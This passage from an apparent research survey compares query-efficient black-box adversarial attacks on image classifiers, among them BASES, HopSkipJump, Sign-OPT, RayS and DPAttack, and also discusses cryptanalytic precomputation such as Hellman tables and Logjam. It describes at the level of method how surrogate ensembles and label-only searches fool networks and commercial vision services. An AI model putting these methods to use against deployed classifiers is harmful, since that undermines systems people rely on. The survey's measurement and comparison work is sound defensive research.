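These medians include failed images, whereas many earlier medians look lower because they leave them out. On VGG-16, the median is 6 queries with or without the fallback. The surrogate's gradient alone succeeds on most images within a few queries, and the fallback succeeds on nearly all the rest. When an attack used both, the fallback's ODS steps generally took about ten times as many queries as the gradient steps.

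The counts are also low because the perturbation bound was large. It was about 12.3 for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and 16.4 for Inception v3, whereas the Euclidean tests in the previous section used 5. On each network, all the surrogate attacks had the same bound and GFCS had the lowest median, but a median of 6 queries can't be compared directly with the Square Attack's Euclidean results.

Lord and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs a surrogate at every step. They collected many adversarial examples, extracted the patterns that best described them, and gave SimBA those patterns as its fixed directions. SimBA performed about as well with these as with its smooth waves, and far worse than GFCS. So the surrogate's advantage seems to come from information about the particular image, which no fixed list of patterns contains.

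### BASES

GFCS still needs around a hundred queries for a typical targeted attack. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, reduced this to about three by doing nearly all the work on the surrogates. Their attack, BASES, never searches the image directly. The attacker gives each of N surrogates a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and runs an ordinary white-box attack that minimises the combined loss

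w₁L₁(x′) + w₂L₂(x′) + … + w_N L_N(x′)

Each Lᵢ is small when surrogate i assigns x′ to the class the attacker wants. The result is a candidate that most of the surrogates assign to that class, and the attacker then sends it to the target.

The first candidate uses equal weights. If it fails, the attacker picks one surrogate, makes one candidate with that surrogate's weight raised and another with it lowered, and queries the target with both. The attacker keeps the weights that gave the lower loss on the target, then moves on to another surrogate. With 20 surrogates, the search has only 20 dimensions, and every point in it gives an image with a good chance of fooling the target. Giving the attacker the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights hardly improved the results.

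The main test used 1,000 images and a maximum-norm bound of 16/255. With at most 50 queries per image, BASES made VGG-19 output the chosen class on 95.9% of images, using an average of 3.0 queries. Against DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, it succeeded on more than 99% of images with an average of 1.8 queries. GFCS, with a cap of 500 queries, succeeded on 89.1% of images against VGG-19 and averaged 101 queries. These averages appear to leave out failures. Counting each failure at the cap raises the VGG-19 averages to about 5 for BASES and 145 for GFCS, so GFCS still needs about 29 times as many queries.

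Much of the attack's success comes from transfer alone. On VGG-19, 54% of the targeted attacks succeeded on the first query, before any feedback from the target was available. Adjusting the weights over the remaining queries raised the success rate to 96%. Smaller ensembles did worse, especially one with only four surrogates.

Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose model and full list of labels they did not know. With 20 surrogates and a tighter bound of 12/255, they changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries. Any change in the top label counted as a success, so "dog" to "mammal" would have qualified. This is easier than removing the top three labels, as SimBA did in the earlier test on the same service, or forcing a particular wrong answer.

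### How much the surrogates resemble the target

The surrogates in these tests are closely related to the targets. The BASES ensemble contains VGG-13 and a version of VGG-16 for attacking VGG-19, two larger DenseNets for attacking DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for attacking ResNeXt-50. All the surrogates and targets were trained on ImageNet and came from the same software library. In the GFCS tests, gradients from four surrogates were least successful against Inception v3, the only target with no model from its own family among the surrogates. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) likewise states that success depends on the similarity between surrogate and target.

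Cai and colleagues ran into this limit. They saved the sequence of images that BASES produced while attacking VGG-19, then tried it on six other networks that returned only labels. On five of them, the attack succeeded for nearly every image by the end of the sequence. On the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L-16, the success rate started at 18% and reached only 63%. The ensemble included one smaller transformer among 19 convolutional networks. BASES had tuned the images to VGG-19, so a search guided by ViT-L-16's own scores might have done better.

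More recent tests point the same way. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, ran several attacks with a cap of 100 queries per image. One of them, MCGAttack, trains a generator of adversarial changes on surrogate models and adapts it to the target with a few queries:

| Target | Success rate | Average queries, successes only |
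|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.6% | 4.2 |
| ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) | 49.4% | 30.0 |
| DeiT (a transformer) | 26.6% | 35.2 |
| Swin (a transformer) | 23.8% | 30.8 |
| MambaVision (a state-space model) | 20.9% | 34.7 |
| Inception v3, trained on adversarial examples | 52.8% | 22.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on adversarial examples | 44.3% | 24.2 |

Changing the architecture hurt this attack more than adversarial training did. Song and colleagues had little reason to tune MCGAttack for each target, because they were promoting a rival method that changes the weather or background of a picture without any perturbation bound. Still, the fall from 83% to about 21% is large, and someone who knew only the ResNet-50 result would badly overestimate the attack.

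The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues also includes a hardened network, but the results for it are hard to interpret. In the tests mentioned above, this network misclassified between 39.7% and 49.7% of the images, depending on the attack method. These rates include images that the network would have misclassified without an attack. Since even the weakest method reached 39.7%, most of the errors probably have little to do with the attack.

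Surrogates can be useful even when their training data differs from the target's. Tashiro and colleagues trained five small networks on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with those in the test images, and used them in a label-only attack on ResNet-50. After 10,000 queries, the median size of the change to an image was 0.98, compared with 4.30 without surrogates and 0.57 with surrogates trained on all the classes. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit by training surrogates on ordinary photographs, without knowing the target's training data.

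### The cost of preparation

Query counts leave out the training of surrogate models. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this training is particularly demanding at the scale of ImageNet. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) raises the same objection and treats attacks based on scores or labels as the more realistic threat.

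The objection matters little in practice for attacks on a standard ImageNet classifier, because anyone can download trained surrogates. The library that Cai and colleagues used offered 56 of them in 2022. Training them took a lot of computation, but the attacker doesn't have to repeat it. The objection matters more for a factory's defect detector or a hospital's scan reader, because the attacker may have to collect suitable images and train the networks first. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that finding a diverse ensemble could be difficult for tasks other than image classification.

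Even with free surrogates, preparing an attack takes computing time. Preparing one BASES query with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a graphics card, so an average targeted attack on VGG-19 needs nearly a minute. MCGAttack takes much longer. In tests by Song and colleagues, its training took 69,343 seconds, or about 19 hours, and each image took a further 1,052 seconds. An attacker who attacks more than 66 images spends more time on the images than on the training.

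Lord and colleagues say they are "agnostic" about whether a real attacker would have both class scores and a suitable surrogate. They are interested in what the result reveals about the networks. If designs meant as alternatives to each other share their weaknesses so closely, they must have learned similar functions. They also argue that researchers who study this kind of attacker should know how easy the task is. That seems right, and it means that a defender who promises resistance to 1,000 queries must also specify what the attacker is allowed to have.

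### Precomputation in cryptanalysis

Cryptanalysts have long distinguished between work done once and work done for each key. The standard example is *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980). If a cipher has N possible keys, brute force takes up to N operations for each key attacked. An attacker could instead encrypt one fixed plaintext under every key in advance and store the results in a table with N entries. Given the same plaintext encrypted under an unknown key, they could then look up the key. Hellman found a compromise that needs about N^(2/3) operations per key and N^(2/3) words of memory.

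The trick is to store chains of keys. Let f(K) be the result of encrypting the fixed plaintext under key K and shortening the ciphertext to the length of a key. The output can serve as the next key, so the attacker can apply f again and again. Suppose one chain runs

3 → 8 → 5 → 12

The attacker stores only the two ends, 3 and 12. Later, a target encrypts the fixed plaintext under its secret key, and the shortened ciphertext is 5. This isn't the end of any stored chain, so the attacker applies f once more and gets 12, the end of the chain that starts at 3. They recompute that chain and find that 8 leads to 5, so the secret key is 8.

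A table of N^(1/3) chains, each N^(1/3) steps long, covers roughly N^(2/3) keys, so the attacker needs about N^(1/3) tables, each with a different way of shortening the ciphertext. Finding a DES key, one of 2^56, then takes about 2^37 operations. Building the tables still takes about 2^56 operations, but Hellman doesn't count these because the attacker can do them "at the cryptanalyst's leisure". He checked that this work was affordable by designing a machine, costing about $4 million, that would build the tables in about a year and then find 100 keys a day at roughly $10 each, compared with $5,000 by brute force.

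The price per key stays low only if the machine has a steady supply of keys to break, since it costs the same when idle. Amirazizi and Hellman (1988) showed in *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs* that the usual trade-offs have no asymptotic advantage over exhaustive search, and proposed that many processors share one large memory instead. Oechslin's *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* later halved the number of calculations needed for each key.

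Preparation has threatened real systems that rely on the discrete logarithm. In the number field sieve, nearly all the work depends only on the prime, and only the last stage involves the number whose logarithm the attacker wants. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues spent a week on this preparation for a 512-bit prime, and then needed only about a minute to break any key exchange that used it. Their Logjam attack makes a browser and a server use such a short prime, which many servers still supported because of old American export rules.

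One week's work could be used against 82% of the vulnerable servers because they shared the same prime. Adrian and colleagues estimated that preparation for a single 1,024-bit prime, which a government could plausibly afford, would allow eavesdropping on 18% of popular secure websites. Mathematical cryptographers knew that the work could be reused, but many people who deployed these systems evidently did not. Textbooks had helped to obscure this by describing how to minimise the total time for one logarithm.

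Surrogate models work in a similar way. The shared element is the training data and the style of network instead of a prime, and the attacker can reuse the same 20 surrogates against every image and many different targets. But surrogates reduce the number of queries to the target, the only resource a defender can limit, while Hellman's tables reduce computation. Brute force on DES never needed more than a couple of plaintext blocks.

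Precomputation in cryptography is also more dependable. Once Adrian and colleagues had prepared for a prime, they could compute any logarithm modulo that prime, whereas an attacker with surrogates depends on the target resembling them. But a server's operator can escape the precomputation by switching to a new prime, which forces the attacker to start again. Retraining a classifier on the same data probably protects it much less, because separately trained networks share many of their weaknesses.

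## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Most of the attacks described so far rely on changes in the classifier's scores. A company can hide the scores and return only the top label. In 2018, the NES attack on Inception v3 needed about 230 times as many queries under this restriction. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* still describes label-only attacks as often needing up to tens of thousands of queries, which remains true of some but is badly out of date for others.

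### Where a label is informative

The cat picture in the toy example has a total of 3, so small random changes almost never alter its label. If the total were 0, about half of these changes would produce the label "cat", and each label would show whether the change had raised or lowered the total. Labels are therefore useful only near the decision boundary, where the answer switches from one class to another.

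The attacker can reach the boundary from the other side, starting with a picture that the classifier gets wrong because it has changed far too much. Suppose they choose a pattern of ups and downs that happens to be right for 6,000 of the 10,000 pixels. Moving every pixel by r in this pattern lowers the total by 20r, so the label changes at r = 0.15. The attacker doesn't know this, but they see that the label is wrong at r = 0.5, and they can halve the remaining range with every query:

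| Query | r | Total (hidden) | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | −2.00 | not cat | 0 and 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.50 | cat | 0.125 and 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.188 | −0.75 | not cat | 0.125 and 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.156 | −0.13 | not cat | 0.125 and 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.141 | 0.19 | cat | 0.141 and 0.156 |
| 6 | 0.148 | 0.03 | cat | 0.148 and 0.156 |

This binary search finds the boundary in few queries, but a change of 0.15 is three times the usual bound of 0.05, so the attacker needs a better pattern. Most label-only attacks work this way, shrinking a change that already fools the network. Papers therefore tend to report the size of the change after a given number of queries. To get a query count from those results, one has to pick a bound and find how many queries it takes for the change to fall below it.

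### Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, presented the first effective attack of this kind on ImageNet networks. Their Boundary Attack starts from random noise, or from a photograph of the target class if the attack is targeted. It then repeats two moves:

1. Move the image a short way in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and query the network.
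2. If the image is still adversarial, move it slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if it still fools the network.

The attack adjusts the length of its sideways moves so that about half succeed, the rate expected if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

This random walk eventually finds changes about as small as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change was less than half that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard white-box method, and about a third larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box method. But the attack took about 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images, to reach the point where it stopped improving. Brendel and colleagues point out that it needs far fewer queries to find a change that is imperceptible.

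On MNIST, the Boundary Attack also worked against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5% by making the gradients vanish. It needed only slightly larger changes to the images than it did against an ordinary network. Distillation hid the gradients but did not move the decision boundary much, and an attacker can still find that boundary from the predicted labels.

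### Making a score out of labels

Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute for the missing score. The attacker adds random noise to an image many times and measures the share of noisy copies that get the target label. This share is close to one for an image deep inside the target class and falls near the boundary, where noise often changes the label. The attacker treats the share as the target's probability and estimates its gradient with NES. The attack starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually tightens the allowed distance from the original image.

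The number of queries multiplies because NES needs a score for each of many noisy images, and each score now takes its own batch of queries. The median rises 230-fold, to 2.7 million queries. Starting with a photograph of another class and seeing only one probability accounts for a factor of about 4, and losing that probability too accounts for a factor of about 54. The label-only figure comes from only 100 images.

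### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack learns little from a sideways move that fails, although the failure shows on which side of the boundary the image landed. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Their attack starts at a point x on the boundary, takes B random directions u of length 1, and queries the network a tiny distance δ along each:

estimated direction = average of φ(x + δu) · u

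Here φ is 1 if the network misclassifies the image and −1 otherwise. The average adds directions that lead to misclassification and subtracts the others, so it points into the wrong class, roughly perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker takes a step in that direction, halving its length until the image is adversarial, then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

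The first round uses 100 random directions, and later rounds use more. For a 224 × 224 colour image and a Euclidean norm, the recommended precision makes each binary search about 26 queries long. A thousand queries therefore pay for about five rounds. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested the attack on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, and report these median Euclidean changes:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, targeted |
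|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 33.6 | 9.8 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 11.0 |

HopSkipJump finds slightly smaller changes in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack does in 20,000. In untargeted attacks, its median change in the maximum norm was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, so slightly fewer than half of the images would have met a bound of 0.05. In targeted attacks, the median was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

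### Ray search

OPT, the third attack in the table, comes from a family of methods that search over directions instead of images. For each direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ · θ/‖θ‖ is adversarial

and look for the θ that makes g(θ) as small as possible. A binary search like the one above measures g. The advantage is that g is a number that usually changes smoothly with the direction, so an attacker can minimise it with ordinary optimisation methods even though the label itself only jumps.

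In the toy example, g depends only on how many signs are correct. It is 0.15 when 60% are correct, 0.10 when 65% are, and 0.05 when 80% are. Reducing g to the usual bound is therefore the same task as finding 8,000 correct signs with a score-based attack.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how OPT and Sign-OPT differ. OPT estimates the gradient of g from differences between its values in nearby directions, and each value requires a binary search. Sign-OPT determines only whether g rises or falls. The attacker turns the direction slightly, keeps the old radius and sends one query. If the image is adversarial, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

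Giving up the size of the difference costs surprisingly little accuracy per direction. Ma and colleagues prove that with q random directions at right angles in d dimensions, the squared cosine similarity between Sign-OPT's estimate and the true gradient averages

(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

If an attacker measures exact slopes along q random directions in a d-dimensional image space, the squared cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients averages q/d. For 200 directions and an image of Inception v3's size, the cosine similarity is about 0.027 with exact slopes and 0.022 with only their signs. An attacker who sees only signs needs about 1.6 times as many directions to match the estimate from exact slopes. NES uses two queries per direction and Sign-OPT only one, so a label at the boundary is about as useful as a score for estimating the gradient. Label-only attacks need many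 queries mainly because they start far from the original image and have to find the boundary again after every step.

RayS (2020) searches without estimating a gradient. Like the Parsimonious attack and SignHunter, it considers only patterns in which every number moves up or down by the same amount. The attacker starts with every number moving up, flips the signs in large blocks and then in smaller ones, and keeps a flip if it reduces g. ADBA (2024) removes many of the binary searches by comparing two candidate patterns at the same radius. If only one fools the network, that one is better, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where either pattern crosses the boundary.

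### Adding surrogates and momentum

An attacker with surrogate models can include their gradients among the directions. Ma and colleagues argue that these gradients need more careful measurement than random directions. Random directions are all roughly equally useful, so the sign of the change in g is enough, but a surrogate's gradient may be excellent or worthless. Their attack, Prior-OPT, uses binary searches to measure how much g changes along each surrogate's gradient, and a single query to find the sign of the change along each random direction.

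Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, instead change how the attacker uses the estimates. Their ARS-OPT accumulates momentum from past steps and estimates the gradient slightly ahead, in the direction of that momentum. PARS-OPT adds surrogate models. For an idealised version, they prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, which is generally not true for a neural network.

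They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per network. The first three columns of results give the mean Euclidean change. The last gives the success rate within a bound of about 12.3 against CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions:

| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries | CLIP, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
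| Sign-OPT | none | 48.2 | 8.79 | 9.90 | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.6 | 9.30 | 7.21 | 30.7% |
| Prior-OPT | two | 13.4 | 3.12 | 4.90 | 73.4% |
| PARS-OPT | two | 9.9 | 3.05 | 3.23 | 78.8% |

The surrogates account for most of the improvement. Momentum clearly helps on Swin (a transformer) and CLIP, but on Inception-v4 ARS-OPT ends up slightly worse than Sign-OPT. Restricting the random directions to a coarse 56 × 56 pattern helps much more on Inception-v4, reducing the mean change after 10,000 queries to 3.92 without any surrogate. ZOO and the bandit attack used the same technique.

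These attacks also make poor use of their surrogates at first, because by default they start in a random direction. When Ma and colleagues started Prior-OPT from a white-box attack on its single surrogate, the mean change on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries was 12.2, compared with 18.1 from a random start. But after 10,000 queries it was slightly larger (4.5 against 4.0).

### Untargeted attacks with tens of queries

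The starting pattern matters even more under a maximum-norm bound. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the usual starting patterns are from the boundary of a ResNet-50. The median radius was 0.53 for RayS and 0.34 for ADBA. Their attack, DPAttack, starts from random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the photograph, and moves each pixel value up or down according to the sign of the noise. Constructing this pattern takes no queries, and its median radius is 0.069, already close to the usual bound of 0.05.

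DPAttack then flips signs much as ADBA does, but it keeps neighbouring numbers with the same sign together. On ImageNet, this leaves between about 6,000 and 20,000 groups to search instead of 150,000 single numbers. Liu and colleagues attacked 200 images on ResNet-50 with a maximum-norm bound of 0.05:

| Attack | Success, 50 queries | Success, 200 queries | Success, 1,000 queries | Success, 5,000 queries |
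|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 51.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The DPAttack figures are for the version that uses about 15 queries per image to choose its block size. Another version is faster on the easiest images, but Liu and colleagues chose its block size by seeing which size gave the best results.

The attack also worked on four commercial services, again with a bound of 0.05. It succeeded on every test image against Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, on 90% against Baidu and on 75% against Tencent, with averages of about 20 queries. With 1,000 queries, it failed on 21.5% of images against a large CLIP model and on 51.5% against an ImageNet network hardened by adversarial training. On the hardened network, DPAttack's success rate was only four percentage points higher than that of RayS.

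The older boundary-following attacks do surprisingly badly in this comparison. HopSkipJump fooled ResNet-50 on only 21% of images within 5,000 queries, whereas the HopSkipJump paper reported a median change of 0.017, well inside the bound, after the same number of queries. Different settings may explain this, for example if Liu and colleagues ran the version that minimises Euclidean change. Their comparison with RayS and ADBA, which were designed for the maximum norm, is probably more reliable.

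### Targeted attacks

A targeted attacker has to find a direction that leads to one particular class, and most directions never reach it. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GuidedRay* with a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. They started from the original image and moved in the direction given by the signs of its difference from another photograph. This reached the target class in 10.1% of cases when the photograph was of that class, and in 0.5% when it was of some other class.

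GuidedRay therefore starts from photographs of the target class and varies them by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise. Each variation gives a new pattern, which the attacker tests with a single query. Once a pattern reaches the target class, they refine it with the RayS search. Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per dataset under maximum-norm bounds, giving the attacker one photograph of each target class:

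| Target | Bound | GuidedRay, 500 queries | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | Best older attack, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10) | 0.03 | 14.4% | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-50 (CIFAR-100) | 0.03 | 2.3% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| DenseNet-121 (ImageNet) | 0.2 | 17.1% | 40.2% | 35.5% |

With 30 photographs of the target class, the ImageNet success rate rises to 77.4%. But the bound of 0.2 is four times the usual one and lets each colour value change by 51 brightness steps, which is plainly visible. Against two hardened CIFAR-10 networks, GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of images after 5,000 queries.

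The untargeted version of GuidedRay shows no real gain over RayS on ImageNet. At a perturbation bound of 0.03, both attacks succeeded on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries. Finding a first direction is a serious obstacle only when the attacker wants a specific wrong class.

### What hiding the scores costs an attacker

For an untargeted attack on an ordinary network, hiding the scores no longer brings back anything like the old cost. The Square Attack provides a comparison, since Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran it on ResNet-50 with a maximum-norm bound of 0.05. All four attacks below succeeded on every image, although the images differed and the networks' weights may have differed too:

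| Attack | Feedback | Median queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS (2020) | label | 263 | 522 |
| ADBA (2024) | label | 102 | 249 |
| DPAttack (2026) | label | 39 | 180 |
| Square Attack (2019) | scores | 11 | 73 |

The gap between label-only and score-based attacks has narrowed from a factor of about 24 to about 3.5 in median queries, and from about 7 to 2.5 in average queries. This is because label-only attacks improved, while score-based attacks without surrogates made little clear progress on such networks after 2019.

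DPAttack uses each label only to check whether the answer is wrong, so it gets at most one bit per query. Half of its attacks therefore succeeded with no more than 39 bits of information from the network. The rest of the information came from general knowledge about photographs and networks that the attacker builds into the starting pattern, and hiding the scores does not remove that knowledge. The Square Attack's opening stripes also contain such knowledge.

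Access to scores saves more queries under a Euclidean bound. In tests by Xu and colleagues on Inception-v4, the best label-only attacks without surrogates needed between 6,000 and 8,000 queries to bring the mean change below 5. The Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged about 1,730 queries on the similar Inception v3 with a bound of 5, even with each failure counted as 10,000 queries. The first result is based on a mean change and the second on a mean query count, so they aren't directly comparable, but the label-only attacks probably still need several times as many queries.

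Hiding the scores helps a defender most against targeted attacks. With scores, the Square Attack always reached the chosen class on Inception v3 at a bound of 0.05, with a median of 2,859 queries. GuidedRay, using only labels and one photograph of the target class, succeeded 40.2% of the time within 5,000 queries, even with a bound four times as large. The gap can't be expressed as a ratio because GuidedRay's ImageNet tests don't include the usual bound. This protection also depends on the attacker having no good surrogate models, since about half of the targeted BASES attacks on VGG-19 needed no feedback.

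## How large the decline is on equal terms

ZOO needed about 3.9 million queries to make Inception v3 label a picture of a bagel "grand piano". Five years later, BASES made VGG-19 output a chosen wrong class with an average of 3.0 queries. These figures differ by a factor of more than a million, but they come from different tests. The ZOO figure is for one deliberately hard image and a small Euclidean change, while the BASES figure is an average over successful attacks on a different network, under a maximum-norm bound, by an attacker with 20 surrogate models.

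Such falls are easier to compare in bits, the unit cryptographers use for ciphers. A fall from a queries to b queries is log₂(a/b) bits, so each bit is one halving. From 3.9 million to 3.0 is 20.3 bits. Much of that comes from changes in the test, and tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues show how large such effects can be. The attack in every row below is the Square Attack:

| Test | Queries | Difference in bits |
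|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, Inception v3, maximum norm 0.05, average | 197 | – |
| The same, but the median | 24 | −3.0 |
| VGG-16 instead of Inception v3 | 31 | −2.7 |
| Bound of 4/255 instead of 0.05 | 1,013 | +2.4 |
| Euclidean bound of 5 | 1,100 | +2.5 |
| One chosen wrong class | 4,584 | +4.5 |

Combining two of these changes can have an even larger effect. With the same attack, the median on VGG-16 is 1 query, which is 12 bits below the targeted average on Inception v3.

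### Untargeted attacks on Inception v3

The best series for a fair comparison uses untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a maximum-norm bound of 0.05, a cap of 10,000 queries and no surrogate models. The last two columns show how far the average number of queries has fallen since NES, first calculated the usual way and then with each failure counted as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Average, successes only | Failure rate | Average, failures at 10,000 | Fall in bits, usual average | Fall in bits, with failures |
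|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (2018) | 1,735 | 22.2% | 3,570 | – | – |
| Bandit attack (2018) | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,530 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Bandit attack, rerun | 957 | 3.4% | 1,260 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Parsimonious (2019) | 722 | 1.5% | 860 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| SignHunter (2019) | 471 | 1.0% | 570 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Square Attack (2019) | 197 | 0.3% | 230 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The average number of queries, as usually calculated, fell by a factor of 8.8, or 3.1 bits. This understates the decline because the NES average leaves out the 22.2% of images on which NES failed. If we count each failure as 10,000 queries, the maximum allowed, the decline is 4.0 bits. Even this is probably too low, since many of the images on which NES failed would have needed more queries than that.

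The bandit attack appears twice because its original code had a bug. The code skipped the usual rescaling of pixel values when selecting images that the network classifies correctly, so some of the selected images were wrong. Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this and got an average of 957 queries instead of 1,117. The fix made a larger difference on VGG-16, where the failure rate fell from 8.4% to 2.0%. The NES figure comes from the same paper as the original bandit result and probably has the same problem, but Andriushchenko and colleagues did not rerun NES. If its average also dropped by 14%, the fall from NES to the Square Attack would be 2.9 bits instead of 3.1.

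The series has two other limitations. The Parsimonious result comes from that attack's own paper, so its images differ from those used for the other results. DFO-Diag. CMA, an evolutionary attack from 2019, has a slightly lower median than the Square Attack (20 queries against 24), but it averages 424 queries and fails more often.

How far the count fell also depends on the test. The next table compares NES with the Square Attack in five settings, again leaving out failures:

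| Test | NES, average | Square Attack, average | Fall in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, untargeted, maximum norm | 1,735 | 197 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, untargeted, maximum norm | 1,397 | 73 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16, untargeted, maximum norm | 764 | 31 | 4.6 |
| Inception v3, untargeted, Euclidean norm | 2,938 | 1,100 | 1.4 |
| Inception v3, targeted, maximum norm | 24,780 | 4,584 | 2.4 |

Under the Euclidean bound, the fall is less than half as large as under the maximum norm on the same network. Counting each failed attack as having used the full query cap raises the Euclidean fall only to 1.6 bits. The targeted NES figure comes from the 2017 version of its paper, which allowed a million queries per image. In a later targeted test with a cap of 100,000, the bandit attack averaged 25,341 queries and failed on 7.5% of images, so it had no visible advantage over NES.

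### Measuring ZOO again

None of these comparisons includes ZOO, whose original paper gave no average number of queries to a first success. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this average in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* by attacking 100 images on Inception v3, with nine random target classes per image for the targeted attacks.

| Attack | Untargeted: average queries | Success | Fall in bits | Targeted: average queries | Success | Fall in bits |
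|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 15,631 | 90% | – | 2,110,000 | 78% | – |
| NES | 4,785 | 100% | 1.7 | 34,128 | 98% | 6.0 |
| Bandit attack | 1,259 | 94% | 3.6 | not tested | – | – |
| ZO-ADMM | 891 | 98% | 4.1 | 16,058 | 97% | 7.0 |

ZO-ADMM is Zhao and colleagues' own attack. It estimates gradients from random directions, as NES does, but handles the limits on the change in a separate step. It keeps every pixel value within 0.05 of the original while also penalizing the Euclidean size of the change. NES and the bandit attack have only the maximum-norm bound, and ZOO has only the Euclidean penalty, so the comparison still mixes norms.

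The untargeted ZOO figure is the most useful number in the table. Other researchers quote half a million queries for ZOO, which is 32 times the measured untargeted average, so a history that starts from their number overstates the decline by 5 bits. ZOO did need millions of queries to produce a chosen class, as the targeted figure shows.

In the table, NES needed 62 times fewer queries than ZOO for targeted attacks and 3.3 times fewer for untargeted ones. Both figures fall short of the claim that NES was two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, the untargeted figure by much more.

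NES averages 4,785 untargeted queries here, compared with 1,735 in the earlier series. The difference can be explained by the 22.2% of images on which NES failed within 10,000 queries in the earlier test, because the earlier average excludes them. NES succeeded on every image in this test, so it must have had a higher query limit. If the excluded images had taken about 15,500 queries each, including them would have raised the earlier average to 4,785. A figure of 15,500 is plausible for images that needed more than 10,000, although the two tests used different samples.

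The targeted counts are somewhat uncertain because an appendix table in the same paper gives 340,000 queries for NES and 160,000 for ZO-ADMM, about ten times the main figures, with the same success rates. The main figures are probably right, since another appendix table gives ZO-ADMM 16,390 queries on ImageNet, and the original NES paper's average of 24,780 is much closer to 34,128 than to 340,000. If the larger numbers were correct, the targeted fall from ZOO to ZO-ADMM would be 3.7 bits instead of 7.0.

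Much of ZO-ADMM's gain over NES may come from querying each random direction on one side only. For 20 directions, ZO-ADMM uses 21 queries, including one for the unchanged image, whereas NES would use 40. That is a factor of 1.9, and the full difference between the two attacks in the targeted setting is a factor of 2.1.

Zhao and colleagues also show that an attack can use fewer queries if it makes larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, a version using Bayesian optimisation needed 46 queries instead of 421, a fall of 3.2 bits. But its changes were 13 times as large in the Euclidean norm, and its success rate dropped from 98.7% to 84.1%.

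Dividing ZOO's averages here by the Square Attack's in the earlier tests gives a fall of 6.3 bits for untargeted attacks and 8.8 for targeted ones. Linking the two sets of tests through NES, which appears in both, gives about 5 to 6 bits for untargeted attacks and 8.4 for targeted ones. These estimates are rough because they combine different images, caps and norms. By either estimate, the targeted decline is still less than half of the 20 bits between the bagel and BASES.

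### Counting surrogates separately

Surrogates account for a large part of the rest of the decline, but they give the attacker more to start with. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues object to comparisons that ignore this difference. A new attack that uses surrogates can look more query-efficient than an older one merely because the older one had none.

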